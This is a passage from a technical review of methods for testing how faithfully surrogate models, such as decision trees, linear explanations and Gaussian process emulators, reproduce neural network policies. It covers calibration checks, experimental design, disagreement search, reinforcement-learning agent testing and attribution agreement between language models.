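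This limits what an emulator can certify about states far from any query. In the first table, the standard deviation of 1 at $x=3$ came from the choice of $\sigma$. If the function behaves differently there, the true output could be 50. The ice warning from the discussion of undetectable inputs is an extreme case. If it is zero in every query, its correlation length has no effect on the fit, so it cannot be estimated from the data. The tester's assumptions therefore determine the uncertainty that the model reports once the warning comes on.

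The probability also means something different here than in a random test. Al-Taweel (2018), in *Diagnostics and Simulation-Based Methods for Validating Gaussian Process Emulators*, stresses that a computer model is not a random draw from a Gaussian process. Likewise, the discrepancy between one tree and one network is a fixed function that the tester does not fully know. A 95% range expresses a degree of belief under the assumed rule, and validation shows whether that belief matched the outcomes in the tested part of the domain. A conformal bound needs no such rule but applies only to new cases drawn in the same way as the calibration sample.

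Passing the checks is therefore evidence, not proof, as the mogp-emulator guide also says. But a discrepancy model can fail them and still be accurate enough to use. Bastos and O'Hagan note that an emulator built from many runs has such small standard deviations that tiny errors can look extreme. If the discrepancy model is wrong by 0.001 in a force that ranges from −1 to 1, it may fail every test. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends checking an emulator both on its own and in the calculation that will use it. For a policy, that could mean checking whether the predicted discrepancies lead to the right conclusion about a collision.

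### Policies that randomise

Some policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. PPO networks do this during training, and some still do once deployed. An emulator of such a policy must predict both the average action and how much actions vary around it, and errors in one can hide errors in the other.

*Diagnostics for Stochastic Emulators* (Baker, Challenor and Eames, 2019) gives an example of a poor emulator passing its checks. The simulator produces a wavy curve with random noise that grows with the input. An emulator fitted to 30 runs predicted almost a straight line and treated the waves as noise. Across 45% of the input space, the simulator's true average lay outside the emulator's 95% range for that average. Yet checks designed for deterministic simulators found no problem when applied to 20 new runs, because the overestimated noise made every error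 look ordinary.

Running the simulator more than once at the same input solves this problem. Averaging the repeated runs reduces the noise, which exposes errors in the predicted average, and the spread between the runs tests the predicted noise. Baker and colleagues again used 20 runs, this time testing ten inputs twice each. Two of the ten averages were more than two standard deviations from the prediction, and eight of the ten measured variances fell below the emulator's median prediction, when about five should have. When they divided the 20 runs among only five inputs, the largest standardised error rose to about 4, but the test covered much less of the input space.

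They also tested an emulator of a hospital's annual energy use under randomly chosen weather, with five inputs such as insulation thickness. They fitted it to 150 runs and tested it on 100, and one average was 5.05 standard deviations from its prediction. Only 23% of the measured variances were below the predicted median, so this emulator generally underestimated the noise. Judging by the errors, it handled wall insulation worst of the five inputs.

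A tester who can read the network's action probabilities does not need repeated runs, because the probabilities are a deterministic function of the state. The tester can build an emulator of the probabilities and use the original checks. If only the chosen actions are visible, the tester has to query the same state many times. When two actions are equally likely, even 100 queries in one state estimate the probability with a standard error of five percentage points. The probabilities fully determine the noise in discrete actions, so it needs no separate model. Baker and colleagues' normal distribution suits continuous actions better.

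### Uncertainty estimates for explanations

Researchers who explain classifiers have already borrowed part of this approach. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, explain a single prediction by querying the network on many slightly altered copies of the input and fitting a linear formula to the outputs. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian versions that attach a range to each weight. With 100 altered inputs, the 95% ranges contained the reference weights between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time for Bayesian LIME and between 87.9% and 98.4% for Bayesian SHAP, depending on the dataset.

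But the reference weights came from the same kind of linear formula, fitted to 10,000 altered inputs. With more queries, the ranges shrink around the best linear formula, even if no linear formula describes the network well. Slack and colleagues handle this mismatch with a separate error term, the closest thing in their method to a discrepancy model. They treat the error as random noise that is larger for inputs farther from the original, so the error at one altered input gives no information about the error at its neighbour. The method also covers only inputs near the one being explained, and they leave explanations of a whole model to future work.

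Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, estimate uncertainty from the agreement among many surrogates. They fit about 100 linear formulas to different samples of altered inputs, use each one to rank the parts of an image by importance, and measure how consistent the rankings are. Fitting each formula to a larger sample made the rankings more consistent. Adding more formulas did not, but it made the estimate of consistency more stable.

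The same idea could work with trees fitted to different samples of a network's decisions. If two trees choose different actions in 10% of states, at most one of them can match a deterministic network in each of those states. Their fidelity gaps therefore add up to at least 10%, so at least one tree has a gap of 5% or more. Calculating this bound requires no new queries to the network, which would help someone who has only a fixed log. Agreement among the trees doesn't guarantee that their gaps are small, because they may all be wrong in the same way far from the data.

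Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) combine emulation and explanation in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*. Their workflow fits fast surrogates to a slow simulator, explains the surrogates and uses the explanations to learn about the simulator. They apply it to the design of a hybrid-electric aircraft and to a simulation of urban segregation. They object to choosing surrogates by accuracy alone, since equally accurate ones can rely on different internal logic, and they separate the simulator's randomness from the surrogate's error.

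Saves and colleagues check a surrogate's stated uncertainty by averaging its squared standardised errors and taking the absolute value of the logarithm of that average. A perfectly calibrated surrogate scores zero. This check ignores the correlation between errors. In Bastos and O'Hagan's artificial example, the squared standardised errors for 25 runs added up to 24.4, which would give the emulator a nearly perfect score of 0.024, although its Mahalanobis distance was nearly three times the expected value.

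## Choosing which states to test

A comparison of two policies covers only the states where the tester has queried both. Rollouts provide such states with little effort, but they keep repeating the same sequences of states. A tester who can query both policies at any state can instead spread the test states evenly over the domain of use or search for states where the policies are likely to differ.

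### Spreading states evenly

The simplest design is a grid. With 100 levels for each of mountain car's two variables, as in Dahlin and colleagues' study, a grid has 10,000 states. The drones' ten-level grid has $10^{14}$ states, and a computer making a million comparisons per second would need more than three years to check them all. Grids also repeat the values of each variable. The 10,000 mountain car states contain only 100 different positions, so if disagreement depended on position alone, 9,900 of the queries would add nothing.

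A Latin hypercube avoids this repetition. The tester divides the range of every variable into $n$ equal slices and places $n$ states so that each slice of each variable contains exactly one of them. With five states in mountain car, the slices are 0.36 wide in position and 0.028 wide in velocity. Two possible layouts, with each state at the middle of its slices, are:

| Position | Velocity, diagonal layout | Velocity, maximin layout |
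|---|---|---|
| −1.02 | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| −0.66 | −0.028 | 0 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.06 | 0.028 | −0.028 |
| 0.42 | 0.056 | 0.028 |

Both layouts are Latin hypercubes, but the diagonal one has no car moving fast to the right on the left slope, or fast to the left on the right slope. A maximin design places the states so that the two closest are as far apart as possible. The closest states are about 1.4 slice widths apart in the diagonal layout and 2.2 in the other, which is the most that a Latin hypercube of five states allows.

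A common rule of thumb for the number of states is ten per input, which would mean 20 for mountain car and 140 for the drones. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, defend the rule for the first batch of simulator runs. They model the output as a Gaussian process in which the correlation between two inputs is

$$\exp\Big[-\sum_j \theta_j\,(x_j - x'_j)^2\Big],$$

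with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. A larger $\theta_j$ means that the output responds more strongly to input $j$. The difficulty of prediction depends mainly on the total, $\tau = \sum_j \theta_j$, and on whether a few inputs account for most of it. For a fixed total, the number of inputs matters much less.

In simulations with 5 to 20 inputs, ten runs per input gave an average error of at most about 10% of the output's range when $\tau$ was 10 or less. When $\tau$ was 20 or more, this rule usually failed unless a few inputs dominated. Adding runs also helped least where the rule failed. With 15 inputs, the fitted rates imply that halving the average error takes about twice as many runs at $\tau = 3$ but about 200 times as many at $\tau = 40$. Loeppky and colleagues therefore recommend a small first experiment, which either gives good predictions or shows that the function is too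 complicated to predict with any practical number of runs.

The rule depends on smoothness, which a policy's actions lack. In *Computer Experiments*, Harari, Bingham and colleagues (2018) calculated how many runs an emulator needs to reduce its typical uncertainty to 5% of its initial value. For a smooth four-input simulator of yeast cells, the minimum was 21 runs. For a rougher four-input function, which still had no jumps, the minimum was 112, while the rule gives 40.

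The rule also targets average error, but a certificate for every state has to bound the largest error. Loeppky and colleagues describe an Arctic sea ice simulator with 13 inputs. After 69 runs, the average error for two of its outputs was between 9% and 10% of the range, which met their target, but the largest errors were 47% and 56%. After 157 runs, the largest errors were still 45% and 49%. Because 12 of the first 81 runs had failed to converge, they suspect the simulator behaves erratically in parts of the input space. A network that switches actions abruptly in a few places could also produce a small average error and a large maximum error.

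If two deterministic policies agree at every point of a grid, they cannot disagree throughout any box as wide and as high as the grid's spacing, because a box of that size would contain a grid point. This guarantee requires no assumption about smoothness. On a 100 by 100 grid for mountain car, such a box spans about 0.018 in position and 0.0014 in velocity.

A grid can miss thinner regions of disagreement. The three-leaf tree discussed earlier disagrees with its network in a triangle 0.001 high, just above zero velocity. A grid with 100 evenly spaced velocities has a row at 0.0007, which crosses the triangle. With 101 velocities, the nearest rows are at 0 and 0.0014, on either side of the triangle, so the larger grid would find no disagreement. Small random designs usually miss even some larger regions. For example, a random Latin hypercube of 20 states has at most a 20% chance of placing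 a state in a region that covers 1% of the rectangle.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next state

A sequential design uses the results so far to pick the next query. With an emulator, the simplest rule is to query the state where the predicted variance is greatest. In the earlier example with runs at 0 and 1, this rule would choose 3 over the other inputs in the table, because 3 is farthest from the data. The rule covers the domain well but puts many queries at the domain's edges, including states where the network's action is never in doubt.

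The alternative is to query the states where the emulator gives the highest probability of a mismatch. In the earlier example, that probability was 31% at a predicted score of −0.05. At −0.3, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, it would be about 0.1%, so that state would have low priority. This rule concentrates queries near boundaries that the emulator has already roughly located. It may never query a distant region where the emulator wrongly gives a low probability of mismatch, so it makes sense to alternate the two rules.

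History matching works by elimination. Statisticians use it to find which inputs could have led a simulator to produce an observed value $z$. For each input they compute an implausibility,

$$I(x) = \frac{|z - m^*(x)|}{\sqrt{v^*(x) + v_e}},$$

where $m^*$ and $v^*$ are the emulator's mean and variance and $v_e$ allows for errors in the observation and the simulator. They discard inputs with an implausibility above 3, run the simulator at new inputs in the region that remains, refit the emulator there and repeat.

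A tester can find a network's decision boundary by setting $z$ to zero, the score at which the action switches, and dropping $v_e$. If a state has a predicted score of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its implausibility is 0.5 and the tester keeps it. With the same standard deviation, a score of −0.5 gives an implausibility of 5, so the tester discards the state. After several rounds, only a band around the boundary remains. Outside it, the emulator predicts a single action with little uncertainty, and the tester can compare that action with the tree's.

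This saves queries only if the emulator's uncertainty is realistic. If its standard deviations are too small, the tester may discard a region where the network switches actions, and later rounds never return to it. The tester therefore has to run Bastos and O'Hagan's checks before each round of discarding, using fresh states that cover the regions about to be discarded.

### Querying the network while the tree grows

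Tree extraction used sequential queries long before VIPER. An ordinary decision tree divides the data at each split, so the splits near the bottom are chosen using very few examples. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) solved this problem with the TREPAN algorithm. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and has the network label them, so every split is chosen using at least 1,000 examples.

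TREPAN also chooses which part of the tree to extend. It expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the tree's rate of disagreement there. A node reached by 40% of inputs with 95% fidelity scores 0.02, while a node reached by 5% with 50% fidelity scores 0.025 and comes first. A node that no input reaches scores zero, however badly the tree fits there. To make the tree faithful over a particular domain of use, its builder would have to compute reach over that domain.

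On four data sets, TREPAN's trees had at most 15 internal nodes and agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik report no fidelity for trees built without queries, so these figures do not show how much the queries helped. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. On the heart disease data, for example, their accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for trees built by the standard algorithm C4.5.

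TREPAN stops splitting a node once it estimates, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. This resembles a small certificate for each leaf, but TREPAN keeps querying until the condition holds, which gives a leaf several chances to pass by luck. Another weakness is that the certificate would apply to inputs that TREPAN generates by drawing each variable separately from its own distribution, subject to the conditions on the path. In mountain car, this would combine any recorded position with any recorded velocity within those conditions and produce many states that never occur in a rollout.

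The 2017 method of Bastani and colleagues preserves more of the structure in the data. It fits a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs and draws new inputs from the part of the mixture that satisfies a node's conditions. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that do not reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, the older method needs about 200,000 draws to get 200 usable examples, whereas sampling within the node needs 200.

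The extracted trees matched their models better than CART trees did in all 12 listed comparisons, though often by a small margin. In mountain car, their fidelity was 81.3%, compared with 78.6% for CART. In pendulum, where the action is continuous, their mean squared error was 0.56, compared with 1.66 for CART. The extracted trees were also more repeatable than born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, two extractions from the same diabetes model shared 67% of their nodes on average, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

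Those fidelity scores come from held-out data from the original distribution, so they do not show whether fresh queries improve fidelity outside it. The mixture may not help much far from the data, because a normal distribution rarely produces values far from its mean. For example, if no recorded state lies in a corner of the mountain car rectangle, the mixture will seldom generate a state in that corner.

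Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose queries by how much information they are expected to provide. Their method, EAGLE, explains a single prediction by fitting a linear formula to the network's outputs at altered copies of the input. At each step it generates a pool of candidates and queries those expected to reduce the uncertainty about the formula's weights the most. Chugh and colleagues prove that this amounts to choosing the candidate $z$ with the largest value of

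$$w(z)\; z^\top V z,$$

where $V$ is proportional to the current uncertainty about the weights and $w(z)$ is smaller for candidates farther from the input. Distant candidates reveal more about a slope but are less relevant to the prediction. With a single variable $z$ measured from the original input and $w(z) = \exp(-z^2/r^2)$, the best query lies at distance $r$, towards the edge of the neighbourhood.

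Chugh and colleagues report that EAGLE's explanations vary less from run to run than those of earlier methods. But $V$, like an emulator's variance, does not depend on the network's answers, so a surprising answer doesn't lead to more queries in its region. That is reasonable if a linear formula is correct and only its weights are unknown. Checking a surrogate, however, means testing whether its form is correct, so surprising answers should influence the next query.

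### Searching for disagreement

A disagreement search treats the difference between the policies as a quantity to maximise. For continuous actions, the quantity is the distance between the two outputs. For discrete actions, a plain count of mismatches gives no direction to follow, since it is zero wherever the policies agree. If $z_b(s)$ is the network's score for action $b$, a more useful objective is

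$$g(s) = \max_{b \ne \hat\pi(s)} z_b(s) - z_{\hat\pi(s)}(s).$$

It compares the network's score for the tree's action with its score for the best alternative. The value is negative where the policies agree, approaches zero as the network comes closer to switching, and is positive where they disagree. A basic search proceeds as follows:

1. Pick starting states in every leaf of the tree.
2. Change each state in small steps that raise $g$, while staying inside the leaf and the domain of use.
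3. Record any state where $g$ becomes positive.
4. Start again from new states until the budget runs out.

A single recorded state where the policies disagree refutes the claim that they agree everywhere in the domain, but not the claim that they disagree on at most 3% of states, because the search looks for disagreements.

If a search finds no disagreement, it may have missed one because of how it searches. In the three-leaf example, both neurons are off across much of the leaf that contains the triangle where the policies disagree. The network's score is flat there, so a search that only follows the slope never moves. Where only one neuron is on, the search climbs to a score of zero and stops. It finds the disagreement only if it starts in a strip between positions −1 and −0.9 and velocities 0 and 0.001, which has twice the area of the triangle. Checking the leaf's corners would find the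 disagreement, since the policies differ at position −1 and velocity 0.001. But a corner check misses disagreements confined to the middle of a leaf, and a box in 14 dimensions has 16,384 corners.

Searching over starting states ensures that rollouts reach each disagreement found. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) run one policy and compare its action with the other's at every step. Whenever the actions differ, they run each policy from that state for a fixed number of steps, record where both end up, and then let the original policy continue. They are interested in disagreements where both policies are confident and end up in states that the policies value about equally, such as whether to merge in front of another car or behind it.

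A tester could use the same procedure on a surrogate to separate mismatches that soon disappear from those that lead to different outcomes. A tree has no value estimates, so the tester would have to use the network's estimates for both. The tester would also need to run the tree, because running the network alone misses disagreements in states that only the tree reaches.

### What search found in 2025 and 2026

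*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained agent with a second policy, the challenger. Its tool, DELTA, first spends two hours looking for starting states from which the agent fails, and logs every action. It trains the challenger on this log, then spends another two hours looking for starts from which the challenger gets more reward than the agent. It mutates promising starts, and favours those that lead to unfamiliar states, give the challenger a large advantage or send the two policies through different states.

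One type of challenger is a behaviour clone, a network trained to copy the agent. In mountain car, the clones performed almost exactly as well as the agent, with a mean reward of −129.0 against the agent's −129.8, but the search found an average of 1,243 starts from which a clone did better. Because the environment is deterministic, two runs from the same start can earn different rewards only if the policies chose different actions at some step. Each of these starts is therefore evidence of a disagreement that the mean reward does not show. Many of the disagreements may be minor, since a start counted even if the clone did better by only a single step. The search also ignored starts from which the clone did worse.

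Search counts are not rates. The agent reached the flag in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes, but the first two-hour search found an average of 167 starts from which it failed. The counts also depend heavily on the search. He and colleagues gave four search methods the same challengers, trained by a method called BCQ, and the same two hours in mountain car:

| Search method | Starts where the challenger did better |
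|---|---|
| DELTA | 3,752 |
| CureFuzz | 1,959 |
| MDPFuzz | 1,854 |
| GMT | 740 |

GMT alone would have found a fifth as many cases for the same pairs of policies. This weakens He and colleagues' argument that a challenger's failure to beat the agent confirms that the agent is close to optimal. The challenger may equally have failed because it is weak or because the search missed the relevant starting states.

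Their repair experiment shows why a tester needs to search again after fixing known faults. They retrained the agents on runs in which the challenger had done better. In mountain car, the retrained agents succeeded from every start that had previously caused a failure, but a new two-hour search found an average of 37 other failures. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, about six of the 252 known failures remained, and a new search found 105 failures. Similarly, a tree refitted to the disagreements from one search could match the network on all of them and still disagree with it elsewhere.

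When each rollout is slow, testers often choose starting conditions by training another model to predict whether the agent will fail. Software engineers also call this model a surrogate, although it does not choose the agent's actions. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trained one on records of the agent's training. Searching with it exposed 50% more failures than an earlier method that sampled many conditions and ran the most promising. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added a reward for test conditions that differ from those already chosen. Their version found up to 83% more distinct failures for a self-driving car and 40% more for a parking task. Such a reward would also help when searching for disagreements between the tree and the policy, because a single badly placed threshold in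 the tree can produce 100 mismatches.

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well failure predictors work in unfamiliar conditions. It introduces a predictor that learns how the environment changes and how the agent acts, then simulates whole episodes. The paper compares it with other predictors, including Biagiola and Tonella's classifier, on parking, a walking humanoid robot and a self-driving car. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

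| Test conditions | DREAMTEST | Earlier classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, familiar | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Parking, target slots absent from training | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Parking, starting positions beyond the usual range | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Humanoid, familiar | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Humanoid, most unusual 5% of starting heights | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Self-driving car, familiar | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Self-driving car, most winding 20% of roads | 0.75 | 0.60 |

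Both predictors did worse on every unfamiliar set, but the drop varied widely. DREAMTEST did almost as well when cars started farther out, but it lost much of its advantage over guessing when the target slot was new. For new slots, the earlier classifier ranked failures below successes more often than not, so it would have steered a search away from the failures.

An imperfect predictor can still save many rollouts. With 50 test runs per task, the best searches using DREAMTEST found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, compared with 11.2 for the best searches using other predictors and 0.5 for random testing. DREAMTEST also found more failures than the other predictors for the car (12.2 compared with 6.8) and the humanoid (21.5 compared with 17.6), although the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant.

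Xu and colleagues also corrected an error in earlier evaluations, which took their success and failure labels from training records even though the agent kept changing during training. When they reran the conditions with the final agent, between 2% and 10% of the labels changed. Anyone who fits or tests a surrogate on a training log faces the same problem, because some recorded actions may come from an earlier version of the network.

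A tester who wants a bound even if the search fails can reserve part of the budget for random states from a declared distribution and compute the bound from those alone. Another option is to plant disagreements of known size, for instance by changing the tree's action in small random boxes, and count how many the search finds. Finding 95 of 100 planted boxes is evidence that the search would probably find a real region of disagreement of similar size. This assumes that real disagreements are no harder to find than planted ones, which the triangle example shows is not always true.

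### Fitting the surrogate to the worst shift

The search for disagreement can also be part of the fitting. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, begin with two inputs that are always equal in the training data. If the network uses one and the surrogate uses the other, fidelity is perfect until the inputs start to vary independently. To prevent this, they choose the surrogate that minimises

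$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(\hat\pi(s+\delta),\,\pi(s+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the disagreement between the two outputs. For every training input $s$, the method looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes the surrogate fit worst. The set $\Delta$ limits how far each variable may move and the sum of all the movements, so it includes large changes in a few variables or small changes in many.

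Lakkaraju and colleagues first sought the narrower goal of robustness to shifts that move the entire distribution by the same $\delta$. Letting each input move separately gives an upper bound on the loss under any such shift and is easier to compute. It also covers changes in the correlation between variables, provided every input moves by an amount within $\Delta$. They prove that if the average worst-case error is at most $\varepsilon$, the surrogate also reproduces the effect of changing any one variable by an amount within $\Delta$, with an average error of at most $2\varepsilon$.

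The method was tested on a five-layer network and three data sets, about bail decisions, school graduation and diabetes. In each case, the explanations were fitted to one group and their fidelity was measured on another, such as defendants in a different state.

| Explanation | Bail, original and new group | School, original and new group | Health, original and new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, several linear models | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
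| Worst-case fit, several linear models | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.76 |
| MUSE, one set of rules | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| Worst-case fit, one set of rules | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.69 |

Fidelity fell by 0% to 7% of its original value for the worst-case fits and by 12% to 23% for the other methods. A small relative drop does not guarantee high fidelity in the new group. On the bail data, the single set of rules lost little but ended at 0.61, below LIME's 0.64. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because both methods use several linear models and start from nearly the same fidelity. Of the two, the worst-case fit had fidelity 7 to 12 percentage points higher in the new groups.

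The procedure searches for the worst case but does not certify it. For linear models, it estimates the most harmful change from the slope of the loss at $s$, and for rules it tries a random sample of changes, so it can miss the true maximum in both cases. The new groups may also lie more than $\Delta$ from the original ones, so their results measure only particular shifts.

A tester could still turn the objective into a certificate. If the new states can be paired with the old ones so that each pair differs by an amount within $\Delta$, then

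$$1 - F_{D'} \;\le\; \Pr_{s\sim D}\big[\hat\pi(s+\delta)\ne\pi(s+\delta)\ \text{for some}\ \delta\in\Delta\big].$$

This bound applies to a slightly weaker engine in mountain car, where the bound based on how much more common each state becomes was useless because almost every state was new. The tester draws old states at random and uses a solver to check whether the policies disagree anywhere within $\Delta$ of each one. Using a search instead of a solver could miss disagreements and make the bound too low. The bound weakens as the engine's effect accumulates, since states late in a rollout may move far and require a large $\Delta$.

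### States that no rollout reaches

A search over all combinations of variables will often find disagreements in states that cannot occur. Biagiola and Tonella avoid this by searching only conditions that satisfy the constraints used in training. In the parking task, for example, no parked car may occupy the target slot, and the car must start within a fixed distance of the centre. They contrast their approach with earlier work that altered mazes until the training distribution could no longer produce them.

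Their constraints ensure that a competent agent could complete the task, so a failure reveals a weakness in the agent rather than an impossible test. That reason does not apply to fidelity, because a tester can check whether the tree and the network steer the same way even if the target slot is occupied. Someone may read the tree to learn what the network would do in that case.

A better argument for leaving out unreachable states is that correcting a harmless disagreement there uses up leaves needed elsewhere in a small tree. Restricting the domain to reachable states makes the surrogate more faithful where it will be used, if it will only describe the network's behaviour under fixed rules.

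Restricting the test to reachable states requires knowing which states are reachable, and a state that never appears in a million rollouts may still be reachable. Proving that a state is unreachable requires a set that contains every reachable state and excludes that one. Chang and colleagues compute rectangles that enclose all the reachable states, but only for one policy and given starting states. A certificate that should still hold if the policy changes would have to allow every possible action at each step.

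Whether a state is reachable also depends on the environment's rules. In mountain car, a car at the left-hand wall, at position −1.2, is never moving right. But if an engineer moved the wall to −1.3, a car accelerating from rest there would pass −1.2 at a speed of about 0.02. A certificate that excluded such states would then no longer cover every state the car could reach, even if neither policy had changed.

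Test reports can handle this by recording, for each disagreement, how the state can be reached. If a rollout under the current rules reaches the state, the disagreement counts towards the fidelity gap in operation. If reaching it takes a specific change, such as moving the wall, the disagreement belongs in a certificate for that change. If nobody knows a route to the state, the report can list it as unresolved, so that anyone who later changes the environment knows to check whether the state has become reachable.

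## Whether matching actions mean matching reasons

A tree can match a network's action in every state of the domain of use and still rely on different inputs, as long as those inputs agree there. The match lets readers predict the network's actions in that domain, but it doesn't show which inputs the network relies on. People who read a surrogate usually want to know this too, so that they can judge what would happen if a sensor failed or the surroundings changed.

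### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose the car in mountain car has two speed readings, $v$ from a radar pointed at the ground and $w$ from the turning of the wheels. The simulated wheels never slip, so $v = w$ in every state. A sensible policy pushes in the direction the car is already moving. Let the network push right when

$$0.7v + 0.3w > 0$$

and left otherwise, and let the tree have a single split that pushes right when $w > 0$. While the readings are equal, both rules amount to pushing right when the speed is positive, so fidelity is 100%.

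The tree uses $w$ rather than $v$ only because of CART's tie-breaking rule, since splits on either reading divide the fitting data identically. The network's weights on the two inputs are also partly accidental. The inputs are always equal during training, so training changes both weights by the same amount. As with the ice warning, the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value unless training also shrinks the weights.

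On ice the readings can separate, because the wheels may spin forwards while the car slides back:

| Situation | $v$ | $w$ | Network's score | Network | Tree using $w$ | Tree using $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ground | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | Right | Right | Right |
| Ice, wheels spinning | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.001 | Left | Right | Left |
| Ice, wheels spinning faster | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.002 | Right | Right | Left |

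Neither tree matches the network in every row, since the network uses both readings.

The tree's explanation was already wrong on dry ground. An engineer who read it would expect a wheel sensor stuck at zero to leave the car pushing left forever, but the network would carry on as before, because $0.7v$ has the same sign as $v$. The explanation is wrong and the actions differ on ice because the training data contain no case in which the wheel reading changes and the other does not. A claim that a policy relies on the wheel sensor is a claim about how it would act in such a case.

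If the two policies matched for every possible combination of inputs, they would depend on the inputs in the same way, but they could still compute their actions differently. A table of the network's outputs for all 108,864 input combinations in the Adult Income data would match the network everywhere without containing any of its intermediate steps.

### Language models that agree on answers

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far models that agree in their outputs also agree in their reasons. Their surrogates are language models with public weights, which researchers often study hoping that the findings also apply to closed commercial models. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

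The main test records a model's log-odds, $\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$, on each of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. It then deletes one sentence of the prompt at a time and records how much $\ell$ changes. This change is the sentence's attribution, a measure of how much the answer depends on it. For every pair of models, the test computes $r^2$, the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers, which runs from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one.

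The study defines four levels of fidelity. Prediction fidelity compares log-odds, attribution fidelity compares the effects of deletions, and mechanistic fidelity compares internal signals. Cross-level fidelity measures how well one model's internal signals predict another's attributions.

| Level | Quantities compared | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Change in log-odds after a deletion | 0.451 |
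| Mechanistic | Attention to each part of the prompt | 0.904 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic | Direction of that change relative to the answer | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention and another's attributions | 0.002 |

The mechanistic rows cover only five models whose internals the researchers could read. In those rows the models look very similar by attention and by the size of their internal changes, but neither similarity carries over to attributions. A little geometry explains why. If a deletion shifts a model's final internal vector by $\Delta z$, and $v$ is now the direction that separates "yes" from "no", then

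$$\Delta\ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z, v).$$

A large shift at right angles to $v$ leaves the answer unchanged. The models mostly agreed on how far a deletion moved the vector, but not on whether the deletion moved it towards "yes" or "no".

When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.719. Across all their tests, prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. Random variation in the models' answers explains little of the gap on the sentence test, since repeated runs of the same measurement agreed at 0.913 or better.

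However, part of the gap comes from pooling questions with different correct answers. As with Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers, two competent models agree partly because both are usually right. Median prediction fidelity was 0.498 on questions whose answer is yes and 0.407 on the rest, while median attribution fidelity was almost the same on both (0.428 and 0.429). On questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity, at above 0.5 compared with near 0.2. The study therefore supports the claim that the models differ in what they rely on better than it supports the claim that they agree closely on everything else.

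A surrogate can still be informative about some inputs. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. On the rest, it was right 47% of the time. A user could therefore tell from the surrogate alone where to trust its explanations more, but would need to look at its attributions, because its confidence in its answers didn't help to identify the reliable cases.

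None of these models was a copy of another. A tree fitted to a network's actions should match them more closely on familiar states, but the two-sensor example shows that the tree's reasons can still differ from the network's.

### What a close fit leaves out

A surrogate can closely match a network's output and still miss what made the network more accurate than a simpler model. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its output. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was $R^2 = 0.92$. On the actual costs, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

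A linear surrogate could not have recovered the network's advantage over the ordinary linear model, because that advantage comes from curves and interactions that no linear formula contains. A reader can learn most of what the network does from the surrogate, but not why it beats a simpler model. The reader would get no warning of this from the insurance surrogate's fidelity score, which was 0.92. A low score would have been a warning, as when Eshbaugh used the wavy function $x\sin x$ as the target and the surrogate's fidelity was about zero, even though the network's $R^2$ was 0.98.

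The reason the surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model is less clear. If both were exact least-squares fits to the cases used for scoring, the shortfall of 0.11 could only come from a linear pattern in the network's own errors, and removing that pattern would raise the network's $R^2$ to 0.98. Training is unlikely to have left such a simple pattern uncorrected, so some of the shortfall probably comes from how the surrogate was fitted or from differences between the fitting and test cases.

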